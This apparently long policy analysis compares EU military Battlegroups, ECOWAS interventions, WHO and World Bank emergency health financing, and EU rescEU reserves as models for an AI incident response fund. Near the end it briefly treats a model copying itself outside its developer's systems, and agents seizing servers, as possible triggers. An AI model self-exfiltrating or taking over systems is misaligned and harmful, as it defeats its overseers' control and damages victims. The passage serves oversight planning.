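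The remaining explanation is a lack of political will, which European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen blamed in 2021, Rettman reported in EUobserver. This can simply restate that governments refused, unless we also know what each one stood to gain. According to Meyer and colleagues, most governments saw the crises in Côte d'Ivoire, Mali and the Central African Republic as French problems rather than European ones. Those that stayed out suffered no large or immediate consequences, and other governments rarely criticised them in public.

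Meyer and colleagues, one of whom served in the EU's military structures, also warn against accepting the official reasons without question. Countries on call sometimes claimed that their Battlegroup did not suit the crisis, even though they could have solved the military problems they named. Self-interest therefore seems to be the main reason they refused. The cost rule added to the incentive to refuse by charging the countries that volunteered, and the availability of French or NATO forces made refusal less embarrassing.

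The unanimity rule matters less than one might expect. In December 2013, military planners proposed sending a Battlegroup to the Central African Republic to help France, but Britain was leading the group on call, and the Carnegie Endowment (2013) doubted that it would be deployed. Two months later, all the EU governments agreed to send troops there, but not the units that had been training for the job. They had to assemble a force from scratch, and it reached full strength only in June 2014.

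### What the Rapid Deployment Capacity changes

By the early 2020s the EU could no longer fill its Battlegroup rota. It had no Battlegroup on standby in the second half of 2023 and was one short in several other periods. The chaotic evacuation of Kabul in August 2021 gave reformers an opportunity, because European governments had been unable to secure the airport without the United States. In 2022 they agreed to create a Rapid Deployment Capacity of up to 5,000 troops.

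The new force became operational on 20 May 2025, according to *Common Security and Defence Policy* (2025), a statement by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. It combines modified Battlegroups with other land, air, sea, space and cyber units that member states can add for a particular mission.

| | Battlegroups from 2007 | Rapid Deployment Capacity from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Two groups of about 1,500 | Up to 5,000 |
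| Time on call | 6 months | 12 months |
| Headquarters | Usually one lent by a member state | Preferably the EU's own military headquarters in Brussels |
| Planning | Broad and sometimes ambiguous tasks | Detailed scenarios, starting with evacuation and the first phase of stabilisation |
| Share of costs paid in common | Roughly 5–10 percent | Roughly 10–15 percent |
| Decision | Unanimous, plus approval in each contributing country | The same |

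Several of these changes address the practical failures of 2008. With its own headquarters, the EU would not need to borrow one from a reluctant government, as Sweden needed to borrow Britain's. The force's command is also steadier, because Eurocorps, a multinational staff in Strasbourg, is on alert to lead it in the field from 2025 to 2027, according to Eurocorps' *European Battle Group 2025 (EUBG)*. Member states confirmed contributions through 2031 at a conference, according to EEAS's *European Union Military Staff (EUMS) Hosts Force Generation Conferences* (2025).

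The financial change is small. For an operation costing €100 million, the countries that send troops would have paid €90–95 million under the old arrangement and would pay €85–90 million under the new one, not counting their own payments into the common fund. Governments agreed on a more detailed funding framework in November 2024, but Meyer and colleagues point out that contributors worry most about unpredictable expenses, such as lost equipment, ammunition and heavy maintenance.

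The decision rule has not changed. The Robert Schuman Foundation's *European Union Military Operations* (2026) explains that one government can abstain without blocking an operation, so not every member has to support it actively. Article 44 of the EU Treaty also allows the EU to hand a task to a smaller group of willing states. But that decision must be unanimous, so any government can still block the operation.

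The troops may also be busy elsewhere. Each European country has only one set of armed forces, and many governments have given priority to NATO since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. OSW, a Warsaw research centre, warned in *The EU Rapid Deployment Capacity* (2024) that promising the same soldiers to the EU and NATO could cause conflict if both needed them at once. It also noted that the EU's deployment scenarios mostly concern its southern neighbourhood, which matters less to members in the north and east.

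EEAS's June factsheet, *European Union Rapid Deployment Capacity* (2026), lists four live exercises and no deployments for the Capacity. A year without a mission is weak evidence of failure, since a suitable crisis may not have arisen. But the factsheet contains no indication that governments have found a way to decide on the next activation more easily than they did over Congo.

### Three decisions in West Africa

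The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) has a legal advantage over the EU because it has standing authority to intervene that no single member can veto. A protocol its members signed in 1999 allows it to act when someone overthrows, or tries to overthrow, an elected government. The protocol's Mediation and Security Council, made up of nine member states, can decide by a two-thirds majority.

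One or two reluctant members clearly matter much less under the ECOWAS voting rule than under the EU's. If each of the EU's 27 governments independently had a 95 percent chance of allowing a deployment, all 27 would allow it only about 25 percent of the time. In a council of nine that needs six votes, a 70 percent chance per government would be enough to approve it about 73 percent of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because real governments influence one another.

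The troops are less firmly committed than the authority to deploy them. Members pledge units to the ECOWAS Standby Force, but those units remain part of national armies, and in practice one or two countries supply most of the troops.

| | The Gambia, 2017 | Niger, 2023 | Benin, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the crisis | 9 December 2016, when the president rejected his election defeat | 26 July, coup | 7 December, coup attempt |
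| Decision | After 8 days, a promise to take "all necessary measures" | After 15 days, an order to deploy the standby force | Same day |
| Deployment | 19 January, after 41 days | None | Same day |
| Request or consent | The newly sworn-in president asked for help from abroad | The deposed president appealed for help from captivity | The government asked while still in office |
| Opponent | An army of at most a few thousand, whose chief said it would not fight | An army of roughly 25,000–33,000, whose command backed the coup | A group of soldiers who had seized the state broadcaster |
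| Lead state's interest | Senegal surrounds the country on land | Nigeria has a long shared border and then chaired ECOWAS | Nigeria is a neighbour with trade and security ties |
| Funding | Mainly the countries that sent troops, with later help from the EU | No common fund announced | Apparently the countries that sent troops |

#### The Gambia

Yahya Jammeh had ruled The Gambia for 22 years when he lost the election of 1 December 2016 to Adama Barrow. He accepted the result, then rejected it a week later. ECOWAS leaders sent mediators and prepared troops in case the talks failed. The approaching end of Jammeh's term gave ECOWAS a clear deadline.

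On 19 January, Barrow took the oath of office at the Gambian embassy in Senegal and appealed for international help. The UN Security Council backed ECOWAS the same day but stressed "political means first" and did not explicitly authorise force. Senegalese troops crossed the border that evening. ECOWAS had assembled about 7,000 soldiers, mostly from Senegal, with aircraft and a warship from Nigeria. The force paused for a last round of mediation, and Jammeh flew into exile on 21 January without a battle.

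Senegal had good reasons to lead. The Gambia cuts deep into its territory, tens of thousands of refugees had fled across the border, and Jammeh had had links with rebels in southern Senegal. The operation did not need rapid mobilisation, because Senegal's army was next door and had more than a month to prepare.

#### Niger

Members of Niger's presidential guard detained President Mohamed Bazoum on 26 July 2023. ECOWAS leaders imposed sanctions four days later and gave the soldiers a week to restore him. On 10 August, after the deadline had passed, the leaders ordered the standby force to deploy. A week later, their defence chiefs said they had chosen a date for the operation but did not reveal it. No troops went in, and ECOWAS lifted most of the sanctions in February 2024.

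Nigeria's president, Bola Tinubu, chaired ECOWAS and had taken a strong stance against coups. But his efforts failed amid divisions at home and in the region, according to *A Foiled Coup in Benin, and a Win for ECOWAS and Nigeria*, an analysis by Nnamdi Obasi of the International Crisis Group. Nigeria's Senate urged him to pursue diplomacy instead. Northern politicians feared a war on their border, where many families have members on both sides. The military governments of Mali and Burkina Faso said they would treat an attack on Niger as a declaration of war against them. The soldiers holding Bazoum reportedly threatened to kill him if ECOWAS intervened.

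#### Benin

On the morning of 7 December 2025, soldiers announced on Benin's state television that they had removed President Patrice Talon. His government asked Nigeria for help, and Nigerian President Bola Tinubu sent fighter jets, which struck positions linked to the plotters. Ground troops moved to Cotonou, the main city. Obasi writes that Benin's government declared the coup attempt over within hours, while Military Africa reports that it did so within 48 hours.

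ECOWAS moved almost as quickly. Arise News' *After failed coup ECOWAS sends standby force to stabilise Benin Republic* (2025) shows that the organisation's first statement that day threatened to use the standby force. The order to deploy followed hours later. Hashim's *Benin Coup* (2025) reports that the ECOWAS chairman, President Julius Maada Bio of Sierra Leone, authorised the deployment, and Nairametrics' *ECOWAS deploys standby force to Benin after attempted military coup* (2025) adds that he first consulted the leaders on the Mediation and Security Council. The force was to include troops from Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana.

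The standby force itself probably did not stop the coup. Stratfor (2025) reports that ECOWAS announced the deployment on the evening of 7 December, and describes Nigeria as driving the intervention with French backing. DW's *Benin* (2025) reported the same day that Talon already considered the situation under control. Nigeria could have sent its jets at Benin's request without ECOWAS, and probably would have. ECOWAS gave the intervention a shared legal basis and provided other countries' troops to help keep order afterwards. It may also have reduced suspicion that Nigeria was acting only for itself, although some Nigerians still accused Tinubu of helping France recover its influence.

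### Why ECOWAS acted in two cases and not in Niger

The 1999 protocol applied to all three crises, so legal authority cannot explain the difference. The lead state's interest cannot explain it by itself either, because Nigeria had at least as much at stake in Niger as in Benin. Nigeria's border with Niger is longer, and both countries were fighting the same jihadist groups. The recognised leader requested help each time, but Talon's request was more useful than Bazoum's because Talon's government still controlled most of the army and could work with foreign troops on arrival, while Bazoum was a hostage.

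The opponent's strength best fits the pattern of when ECOWAS has intervened. In the Gambia, Jammeh's army would not fight, and Benin's coup plotters were a small faction. Intervening in Niger would have risked a regional war against the whole national army and perhaps two neighbouring countries, with no assurance of rescuing Bazoum alive.

Timing probably mattered too, partly because it affected the opponent's strength. Niger's army command backed the coup on its second day, saying it wanted to avoid bloodshed within the armed forces, and by 10 August the new rulers had appointed a government. In Benin, Nigerian jets arrived while the outcome was still undecided. Waiting did no comparable harm in The Gambia, where Jammeh lost support as his term ran out. The harm from delay therefore depends on whether it strengthens the opponent, as it usually does after a successful coup.

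Nigerian law may also have made a difference. The president normally needs the Senate's approval before sending combat troops abroad, but if he sees an imminent threat to national security, he can act first and seek consent within seven days. The Senate gave its view on intervening in Niger before any troops moved, but it approved the Benin deployment on 9 December, two days after the jets had flown.

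The three cases cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the strongest opponent also had the most time and the most allies. Counting only these three also makes ECOWAS look more successful than it has been. Obasi lists five countries where it had been unable to stop or reverse military takeovers since 2020: Burkina Faso, Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Mali and Niger. The takeover in Guinea-Bissau came less than two weeks before the coup attempt in Benin. African Business' *Nigeria flexes muscles with Benin coup intervention* (2025) calls the Benin operation the first military intervention to stop a coup under the 1999 protocol, 26 years after members signed it. The five takeovers support the explanation based on the opponent's strength, since in each country soldiers had taken control of the state before ECOWAS could respond.

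### Can an unused force still be useful?

Defenders of the Battlegroups can argue that it is unfair to judge them by how often they have been deployed. An army that never fights may have prevented a war, and armies that train together will work better together later.

The argument that the Battlegroups are useful for training has some merit. Meyer and colleagues accept that they improved military cooperation in Europe. The 2026 live exercise involved up to 2,500 troops, and 13 member states contributed directly, according to EEAS's *EU Crisis Management Military Exercise 2026* (2026). But governments can hold exercises without keeping thousands of soldiers on call, and they would save much of what Sweden spent in 2008. Soldiers may also learn more from real operations. The Robert Schuman Foundation describes EU missions as an unrivalled training opportunity for smaller armed forces. Meyer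 and colleagues conclude that these side benefits cannot make up for the Battlegroups' failure at their main task.

In September 2008, Carl Bildt, then Sweden's foreign minister, suggested routinely sending the EU Battlegroup on call to places that mattered to the EU. This would test how quickly it could move and give the soldiers useful work while on standby. Regular small deployments might also make a larger one seem less exceptional to the governments that have to approve it.

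Deterrence is harder to judge, because an attack that never happens leaves no record. Armed groups in Congo, Mali and the Central African Republic were already fighting when EU governments discussed sending Battlegroups, so the units had not deterred those conflicts. A threat works only if the other side believes the force will come, and anyone could see that the EU had never sent a Battlegroup. A larger force with the same voting rule and the same reluctant contributors would not be a much stronger deterrent.

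The West African cases give better evidence that a threat to intervene can work and that it can fail. The threat worked in The Gambia, where Jammeh left once he faced a larger army, a fixed date and a neighbour that was plainly ready to intervene. In Niger it failed, which damaged ECOWAS's credibility, and it may have backfired. The ultimatum gave the new rulers time to find allies, and in September 2023 they signed a defence pact with Mali and Burkina Faso. All three countries left ECOWAS in January 2025.

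Obasi thinks the action in Benin warned other would-be coup leaders in the region. It may well discourage a small faction that hopes to seize power within hours. Plotters who expect the whole army to join them can still take encouragement from Niger, where ECOWAS ordered its force to deploy but never sent it.

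## Emergency health money: the WHO fund and the World Bank's pandemic insurance

Governments risk less when they commit money than when they commit soldiers, so emergency funds ought to be easier to use than standby forces. After the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, the World Health Organization (WHO) created a pool of cash that its officials can release within a day, and the World Bank created a facility that was mainly insurance and paid out only when an outbreak met published conditions.

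The WHO fund and the World Bank's pandemic insurance were both responses to slow funding during the Ebola outbreak, which killed more than 11,000 people. WHO first estimated that an effective response would cost $5 million for the first month. Three months later the estimate was $71 million, and a month after that it was $490 million. *The devil's in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports these figures from Ritchie and Plant. *Japan's contribution to making global health architecture a top political agenda* notes that the world had too little money for outbreaks and no good way of paying it out.

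### Cash that officials release

WHO's Contingency Fund for Emergencies has taken contributions since 2015. It works in four steps:

1. Governments and foundations pay into a common pool and do not tie their money to particular diseases or countries.
2. WHO staff dealing with an emergency request a sum, and WHO officials decide whether to release it.
3. The money pays for the first experts, laboratory tests and protective equipment until slower donors pay. Officials can release more if the emergency grows.
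4. Unspent money returns to the pool, and WHO asks donors to replace the rest.

An outbreak does not have to kill a set number of people or cross a border before the WHO fund can release money. In the terms used earlier, the fund is a reserve, and an official judges whether to activate it.

### Insurance that paid on conditions

The World Bank launched its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in 2016 and added the insurance in July 2017. The facility had a small cash window for flexible grants and an insurance window of up to US$425 million, according to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020). The insurance worked as follows:

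1. The Bank sold US$320 million of catastrophe bonds. Investors handed over that sum, received regular interest and would get their money back in July 2020 unless a covered outbreak met the conditions.
2. Insurance companies promised another US$105 million through contracts called swaps. Donors paid the premiums for both.
3. When a possible outbreak appeared, a formal notice started the monitoring. An outside firm, AIR Worldwide, compared WHO's figures with the conditions.
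4. If the outbreak met them all, investors lost some or all of their money to the facility.
5. A steering body divided the payout among the affected countries. Only Australia, Germany and Japan could vote on it.

The trigger was only partly automatic. It released the money without a vote, but three donor governments still had to decide who received it.

| | WHO fund | World Bank cash window | World Bank insurance window |
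|---|---|---|---|
| Who could ask | WHO staff handling the emergency | The affected government | No request needed to start a payout |
| Who decided | WHO officials | The steering body | AIR Worldwide checked the conditions, then the steering body divided the money |
| Limit | The fund's balance | The cash donors had paid in | US$425 million, with lower limits for some diseases |
| Speed | Often 24 hours or less | Days after approval | At least 14 weeks from the start of an outbreak |
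| Refilling | Voluntary | Voluntary | New bonds and new premiums |

### Why the insurance did not pay for Ebola in DR Congo

The insurance came in two classes. Class B covered Ebola and was worth US$150 million: US$95 million in bonds and US$55 million in swaps. According to Artemis (2018), a news service on this kind of insurance, investors would lose 30 percent of it once an Ebola outbreak had caused 250 confirmed deaths and spread to a second country. That first payment would have been US$45 million.

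An outbreak that began in eastern DR Congo in 2018 soon passed the first threshold:

| Condition | Required | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths overall | 250 | About 1,700 by July 2019 |
| Deaths in a second country | 20 | 4, in Uganda |

The insurance paid nothing. Sixteen more deaths in Uganda would have met the second condition without changing what DR Congo needed.

Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan (2025) argue in *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* that critics blamed the wrong part of the design. The Bank had bought cover against epidemics in several countries, and this outbreak stayed almost entirely within one. On their view, the trigger worked, and the mistake was in the choice of what to insure. This is fair to the people who designed the trigger but little comfort to those the facility was meant to help. The cost of an outbreak depends on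 how many people it infects and how hard they are to reach, and whether it crosses a border is a poor measure of either.

The two-country rule can also penalise a country when its neighbour contains an outbreak. During another Ebola epidemic in 2026, Uganda detected no new cases after 16 July while the disease kept spreading in DR Congo, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). Ugandan doctors' success in containing the disease would make a payout to DR Congo less likely under a rule that counts deaths in a second country.

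The facility's cash window, which relied on judgement rather than a formula, was more useful against Ebola than its insurance. At the Congolese government's request, the window sent US$50 million to WHO and UNICEF in 2019 for the earlier outbreak, slightly more than the insurance would have paid at its first threshold. It had also paid US$11.4 million for a smaller outbreak in 2018.

### COVID-19: the conditions and the calendar

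For a coronavirus, the Bank's conditions included at least 250 cases, 250 deaths in the countries it counted, and at least 20 deaths in each of two countries. Laboratories had to confirm more than 20 percent of cases. Twelve weeks had to pass after the outbreak began, and the number of cases still had to be growing exponentially.

| Date | Event | Days since China's first report to WHO |
|---|---|---|
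| 31 December 2019 | China reports the outbreak | 0 |
| 24 March 2020 | The twelve-week wait ends | 84 |
| 31 March–13 April | AIR Worldwide's two-week measurement of growth | 91–104 |
| 16 April | AIR Worldwide's report confirms that the outbreak has met every condition | 107 |
| 27 April | The steering body allocates the money to 64 countries | 118 |
| 15 May | Investors' money is due | 136 |
| 30 September | The last of the money has reached the recipients | 274 |

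The design caused most of the delay before April. Zhu, a critic cited by Tacheva and colleagues, calculated that the earliest possible payout date was 9 April, only a week before AIR Worldwide's report. Dividing and transferring the money took the remaining months, and no trigger can speed up those steps.

The payout was US$195.84 million, which Artemis breaks down by class. Class A, worth US$275 million, mainly covered influenza and could lose only 16.67 percent of its value, or US$45.84 million, to a coronavirus. Class B lost all of its US$150 million. Each country received between US$1 million and US$15 million, with an average of about US$3 million. The amount depended on its population and reported cases, with extra weight for fragile states.

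The Bank points out that the poorest countries had reported only 4,653 cases when the trigger was met, 0.62 percent of the world total. By that measure the money came early in their epidemics. But countries with few laboratories report few cases, so the figure probably makes the payout look more timely than it was. Zhu would have sent money to poor countries before the virus arrived, when border checks and hospital preparations could do the most good. The facility's rules did not allow this, because only countries already affected could receive money.

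### Did investors or poor countries get the better deal?

In 2019 the facility seemed to favor investors. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, calculated that it had paid them about $75.5 million and outbreak responders $31 million. The campaign group Global Health Advocates estimated that the insurance cost $39 million a year in premiums and fees, for expected payouts of $20 million.

Until COVID-19, premiums exceeded payouts. The pandemic then triggered a payout of US$195.8 million, US$88.6 million more than the US$107.2 million donors had paid in premiums. Bondholders lost US$132.5 million of their US$320 million, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million* (2020), and the swaps supplied the rest of the payout. Meenan's *The future of pandemic financing* also concludes that the facility paid out more than the public money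 put into it.

Neither total shows whether the insurance was a sensible purchase, since insurance can be worth buying even if it never pays out, and a payout doesn't prove the price was good. Donors could reasonably have paid investors more than the expected payouts in return for getting money quickly, but the money didn't come quickly. The same US$107.2 million held as cash could have gone out in January 2020, when a smaller sum might have done more.

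Lawrence Summers, a former chief economist of the Bank, called the facility "an embarrassing mistake" and blamed governments and officials who wanted something innovative to announce. Madhav and colleagues are more forgiving. They think the complicated conditions were a compromise between recipients, who wanted money early, and investors, who wanted proof that an outbreak was serious and still getting worse. They also note that no fund at the time could have paid for the whole response to COVID-19.

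Devex's *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back* argued for improving the facility rather than scrapping it. The Bank shelved its planned second version in 2020 and closed the facility in April 2021.

### How the WHO fund has performed

WHO says its fund often releases money within 24 hours, and the dates of recent releases are consistent with that. The figures below come from WHO's *Allocations*.

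| Emergency | First release | Later release |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake in Myanmar, 28 March 2025 | US$5 million on 29 March | None listed |
| Ebola in Kasai, DR Congo, declared 4 September 2025 | US$500,000 on 3 September | US$1.5 million on 8 September |
| Marburg virus in Ethiopia, November 2025 | US$300,000 on 13 November | US$700,000 on 26 November |
| Ebola in DR Congo and Uganda, May 2026 | US$500,000 on 15 May | US$3.4 million on 19 May |

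In Kasai, officials released money a day before WHO publicised the government's declaration, and the outbreak was over by 1 December. The money cannot be the only reason for this outcome, because other outbreaks received funding just as fast and went much worse.

The clearest example is the Ebola epidemic of May 2026, when money released within a day could not make up for late detection or buy a vaccine that had not been made. Anderson (2026) reported in *WHO: Ebola Outbreak Is a Deadly Regional Threat But Not a Global Pandemic Risk* that WHO officials thought the outbreak had probably begun a couple of months before anyone identified it. Local tests were designed for a more common type of Ebola, and samples had to travel 1,700 kilometres to a laboratory that could recognise this one. No vaccine was licensed, and the most promising candidate was six to nine months away.

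The fund's US$3.9 million was also a small part of what responders needed. WHO (2026) announced a joint plan with Africa's disease control agency that sought US$518 million for June to November. At that average rate of spending, the fund's money would have lasted about a day and a half. By mid-November the epidemic had killed more than 5,400 people, and late pay for health workers was slowing the response, according to allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026).

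#### A fund that donors may or may not refill

The fund has been spending faster than donors replace the money.

| US$ million | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 22.0 | 10.6 | 19.5 by 16 November |
| Released | 51.5 | 29.6 | More than 10 in the first half |

Contributions to the WHO fund fell by 87 percent between 2022, when they reached US$80 million, and 2025. Norway, Ireland and Canada gave nearly 90 percent of the 2025 total. Germany gave about US$110,000 that year and US$2.3 million in 2026. Such swings make it hard for WHO to know what it can promise.

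The fund's target is US$100 million. It entered 2026 with US$19.5 million, according to Health Policy Watch's *Grim warning of dwindling funds for emergencies*. That would have covered fewer than four releases the size of the one for Myanmar. In July WHO still described the balance as critically low.

WHO also has fewer people to spend the money well. *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that after the United States withdrew, WHO cut its base budget for 2026–2027 by 21 percent and planned to lose nearly a quarter of its staff by mid-2026. An emergency fund can pay for temporary experts, but it depends on permanent staff to notice the outbreak, request the money and manage those experts.

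### Declaring an emergency without the power to command

WHO's director-general can declare a public health emergency of international concern under the International Health Regulations, the treaty on cross-border disease. The director-general first consults the countries affected and normally an expert committee. On 17 May 2026, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared the Ebola epidemic an emergency before the committee had met, the first time a director-general had done so. The committee agreed two days later.

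Recent amendments to the regulations add a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", for diseases that have spread widely between countries or are at high risk of doing so. Tedros decided that the epidemic did not meet that definition.

A declaration at either level draws attention and lets WHO issue recommendations, but states do not have to follow them. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) advised countries not to close their borders or restrict travel or trade. By 20 May the United States had banned citizens of DR Congo and Uganda from entering. Tedros could criticise such bans but not lift them. When the US secretary of state complained that WHO had been late to identify the outbreak, Tedros replied that WHO supports countries' own work rather than replacing it.

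The fund does not depend on a declaration, and WHO released its first US$500,000 two days before this declaration. Other institutions do link funding to a declaration. Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, has a US$500 million fund for buying vaccines within days of a declared emergency, though a committee makes the final decision. A declaration can therefore release money even when it cannot compel a government to do anything.

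A similar office for AI could warn governments and pay for help after an incident, but it could not order an emergency pause. WHO's position would be even weaker if it had to stop a company from doing something profitable rather than ask a government to keep its border open.

### What an AI fund could buy in 48 hours

If an AI response fund first released US$500,000, as WHO often does, the money would pay for about one day of OpenAI's search through its old records for other breaches. It could cover a much larger share of the cost of responding to a single incident.

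The fund could hire a forensic security firm for a victim that cannot afford one. It could rent chips and run a downloadable model to analyze attack logs, as Hugging Face did. OpenAI's search cost roughly US$71 per chip per day, so 100 chips for two days would cost about US$14,000. The fund could also fly in engineers, pay their employers for their time and set up clean servers for a hospital or a public agency while investigators examined the old ones.

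These purchases are affordable, but the fund would have to sign contracts and vet people beforehand, and pay every year to keep them available.

Emergency funding can pay to bring experts together, but securing a model's weights or halting its development requires the developer's consent or a legal order. Wasil and colleagues want those steps taken within 48 hours too.

### Which automatic conditions would be hard to write

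Madhav and colleagues say a good trigger should be simple, transparent, objective, verifiable and agreed in advance. Each obvious trigger for an AI fund fails at least one of these tests or would come too late.

| Possible condition | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Damage above a fixed sum | Victims may not know they have been attacked. Australia learned of the Medicare breach after 83 days |
| Harm in at least two countries | The Hugging Face break-in would not have qualified, because both companies were American |
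| A model copying itself outside its developer's systems | The developer holds most of the evidence and may have reasons to dispute it |
| Rapid growth in the number of systems affected | Agents took control of several groups of Hugging Face's servers in under 13 hours, so two weeks of measurement would be useless |
| An official declaration of an AI emergency | Officials may hesitate for political reasons, or declare too readily if their own organisation receives the money |

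The drafters would also have to decide what counts as one event. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers and property owners went to court over whether the two planes that hit the World Trade Center were one attack or two. An AI fund that paid a fixed amount per event could face a similar dispute over whether OpenAI's hundred-odd notifications called for a single payment or one for each notification.

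The World Bank and WHO chose the conditions for pandemic payouts using records of past outbreaks. AI incidents have a short history, and the systems change every few months, so private investors would probably demand a high price to cover AI emergencies or insist on strict conditions like those that delayed the money for COVID-19.

A modest cash fund run by officials is therefore the better model for the first days of an emergency. The officials will sometimes pay for a false alarm, but the sums are small and unspent money can be returned. Insurance might still help later to compensate victims of very large losses, where waiting several months does less harm.

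An automatic rule would be much easier to write for refilling an AI emergency fund than for spending from it. Member states could bind themselves to pay fixed shares whenever the balance fell below half its target, which anyone can check without agreeing on what an AI emergency is. Under such a rule, WHO's donors would have owed money before its fund sank to US$19.5 million. Some would still not have paid, since states left more than US$184 million of their compulsory WHO dues for 2025 unpaid. An AI fund should therefore collect its first full balance in cash before it opens.

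## From voluntary offers to owned reserves: EU disaster and cyber response

Before 2019, a European country that needed outside help with a disaster depended on whatever other governments chose to offer. The EU then began to pay for a reserve of planes, field hospitals and other equipment, called rescEU, and let European Commission officials decide where to send it. Governments still make voluntary offers, so the two methods can be compared within one organisation. In 2025 the EU set up a similar reserve of cybersecurity experts, the closest existing model for a team of AI incident responders.

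### How the EU matches requests with offers

The EU Civil Protection Mechanism dates from 2001. It includes the 27 EU members and ten other countries, among them Ukraine and Türkiye, and works as follows:

1. A government facing a disaster, anywhere in the world, asks the Emergency Response Coordination Centre in Brussels for help.
2. The centre, which the Commission staffs day and night, passes the request to contact points in all 37 countries.
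3. Governments that are willing to help make offers.
4. The affected country accepts or rejects each offer.
5. The centre coordinates delivery, and the Commission repays part of the cost.

In 2013 the EU added a pool of teams and equipment that governments register in advance. The centre can find a registered firefighting team faster and can rely on it to meet common standards, but the team's own government still decides whether to send it.

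### The fires of 2017 and Italy's request for masks

Voluntary offers work best when disasters strike one country at a time, but the southern European countries that own many of Europe's firefighting planes tend to need them in the same weeks. In June 2017, forest fires in central Portugal killed more than 60 people, and France was among the countries that sent planes. On 24 July, France had large fires of its own and asked for two more planes, but received only one, from Italy. Another wave of fires killed around 50 people in Portugal that October. The 2017 fires led the EU to create the rescEU reserve, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The Union Civil Protection Mechanism’s rescEU reserve* (2026).

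The Mechanism failed more completely during COVID-19. Italy used it to request masks and other protective equipment in late February 2020. On 10 March, Italy's ambassador to the EU, Maurizio Massari, wrote that no EU country had responded. France had requisitioned masks and Germany had restricted exports of protective equipment because both expected to run short.

The Commission added medical supplies to rescEU on 19 March, but the first masks from the new stockpile reached Italy, Spain and Croatia only in early May, more than two months after Italy's request. A reserve that governments start building during a crisis usually arrives too late for the worst of it. Promises to lend AI engineers could also fail if one AI system attacked several countries at once, because each government would want to keep its engineers at home.

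### Who controls rescEU

The table compares four ways of providing equipment. It relies on the 2019 law that created rescEU, as given in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2017)772* (2019), and on the detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/704* (2025).

| Arrangement | Who pays to have it ready | Who decides to send it | When a government can refuse |
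|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary offer | The government that owns it | The same government | Whenever it likes |
| Registered pool | The government that owns it, with some EU help | The same government | It makes the final decision |
| Permanent rescEU equipment | The EU | The Commission, in close coordination with the host and the country asking | It can withhold its own staff from some missions outside the EU |
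| National planes lent to rescEU | The EU pays up to 75 percent | The government that lends them | During a domestic emergency, or for other serious reasons |

A member state buys or leases permanent rescEU equipment with an EU grant and keeps it on its own territory. It can use the equipment at home when nobody else needs it, as long as the equipment can still leave on time. The Commission turns to rescEU only after checking that voluntary offers and the pool are not enough. If two countries ask for the same planes, the Commission has to weigh the risk to lives and infrastructure and the chance that the disaster will spread, among other factors.

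These rules give the Commission much more power over firefighting planes than EU institutions have over the Battlegroups, which can deploy only if every government consents. Governments probably accept this because sending a plane to a forest fire carries little political risk and the EU has paid for the plane.

Most of the planes under the rescEU name, however, still seem to belong in the table's last row. When member states tried to buy medium-sized amphibious planes, the manufacturer had stopped making them and would restart only for an order of at least 20. Negotiations took more than two years. One country signed its contract in 2024 and expects its two planes in 2029 and 2030. The 2019 law let the EU use borrowed national planes until January 2025, and governments later extended the arrangement.

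Borrowing is much cheaper in the short run. In the projects that the European Court of Auditors examined, the EU budgeted €100 million for the two new planes and about €4.8 million to borrow a pair of Italian planes, with crews, for one fire season. Buying costs about as much as 21 seasons of borrowing. But borrowed planes don't enlarge Europe's fleet, and their owner can keep them at home in a summer like 2017.

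### Two fire seasons and an audit

In 2025, 11 countries made 18 requests for help with fires, including Spain's first. The EU sent 38 planes, 20 helicopters and more than 760 people, according to the European Commission. By mid-August, requests had equalled the total for the 2024 season, the European Commission (2025) reported.

The European Commission helped station 777 firefighters from 14 countries in high-risk areas before the 2026 fires began, according to its announcement *EU deploys largest ever wildfire response for 2026 summer* (2026). It also had 22 planes and five helicopters on standby in 12 countries. Hadja Lahbib, the commissioner responsible, said in *Press Remarks by Commissioner Lahbib on the 2026 Wildfire Preparedness Package* that the fleet included the first permanent rescEU helicopter, in Romania.

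When fires broke out in Portugal and France in early July, 118 Spanish firefighters arrived within hours, and three rescEU planes came from Italy and Spain, according to the European Commission (2026). Fires burned about 623,000 hectares of the EU between the start of summer and 2 September. WeBalkans' *EU Civil Protection Mechanism* (2026) reports eight activations for wildfires that season, plus a request from Serbia in late August. Voluntary help remained important. Ukraine sent 70 firefighters to France while fighting a war at home.

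The European Court of Auditors checked nine rescEU missions from 2022 to 2024. All six firefighting missions met their deadlines, which are three hours for a rapid response and 24 hours otherwise. In September 2024, for example, Portugal asked for help a day after severe fires started, and the Mechanism mobilised eight planes from France, Spain and Italy, six of which were rescEU planes.

The other three missions sent electricity generators to Ukraine and Moldova, and all of them missed a 12-hour deadline because the receiving country had not supplied all the delivery details. In one shipment of 100 generators, the last three left two weeks after the others because somebody had entered the stock wrongly in a database.

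Of 225 requests for help in those three years, the Commission turned down 18, or 8 percent. Thirteen of the refused requests came from countries outside the Mechanism, whose disasters did not affect the EU enough to qualify for rescEU. The auditors accepted the reasons for all 18 refusals, but those reasons included planes already being in use elsewhere, the same problem France and Portugal had in 2017.

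#### Building and keeping a reserve

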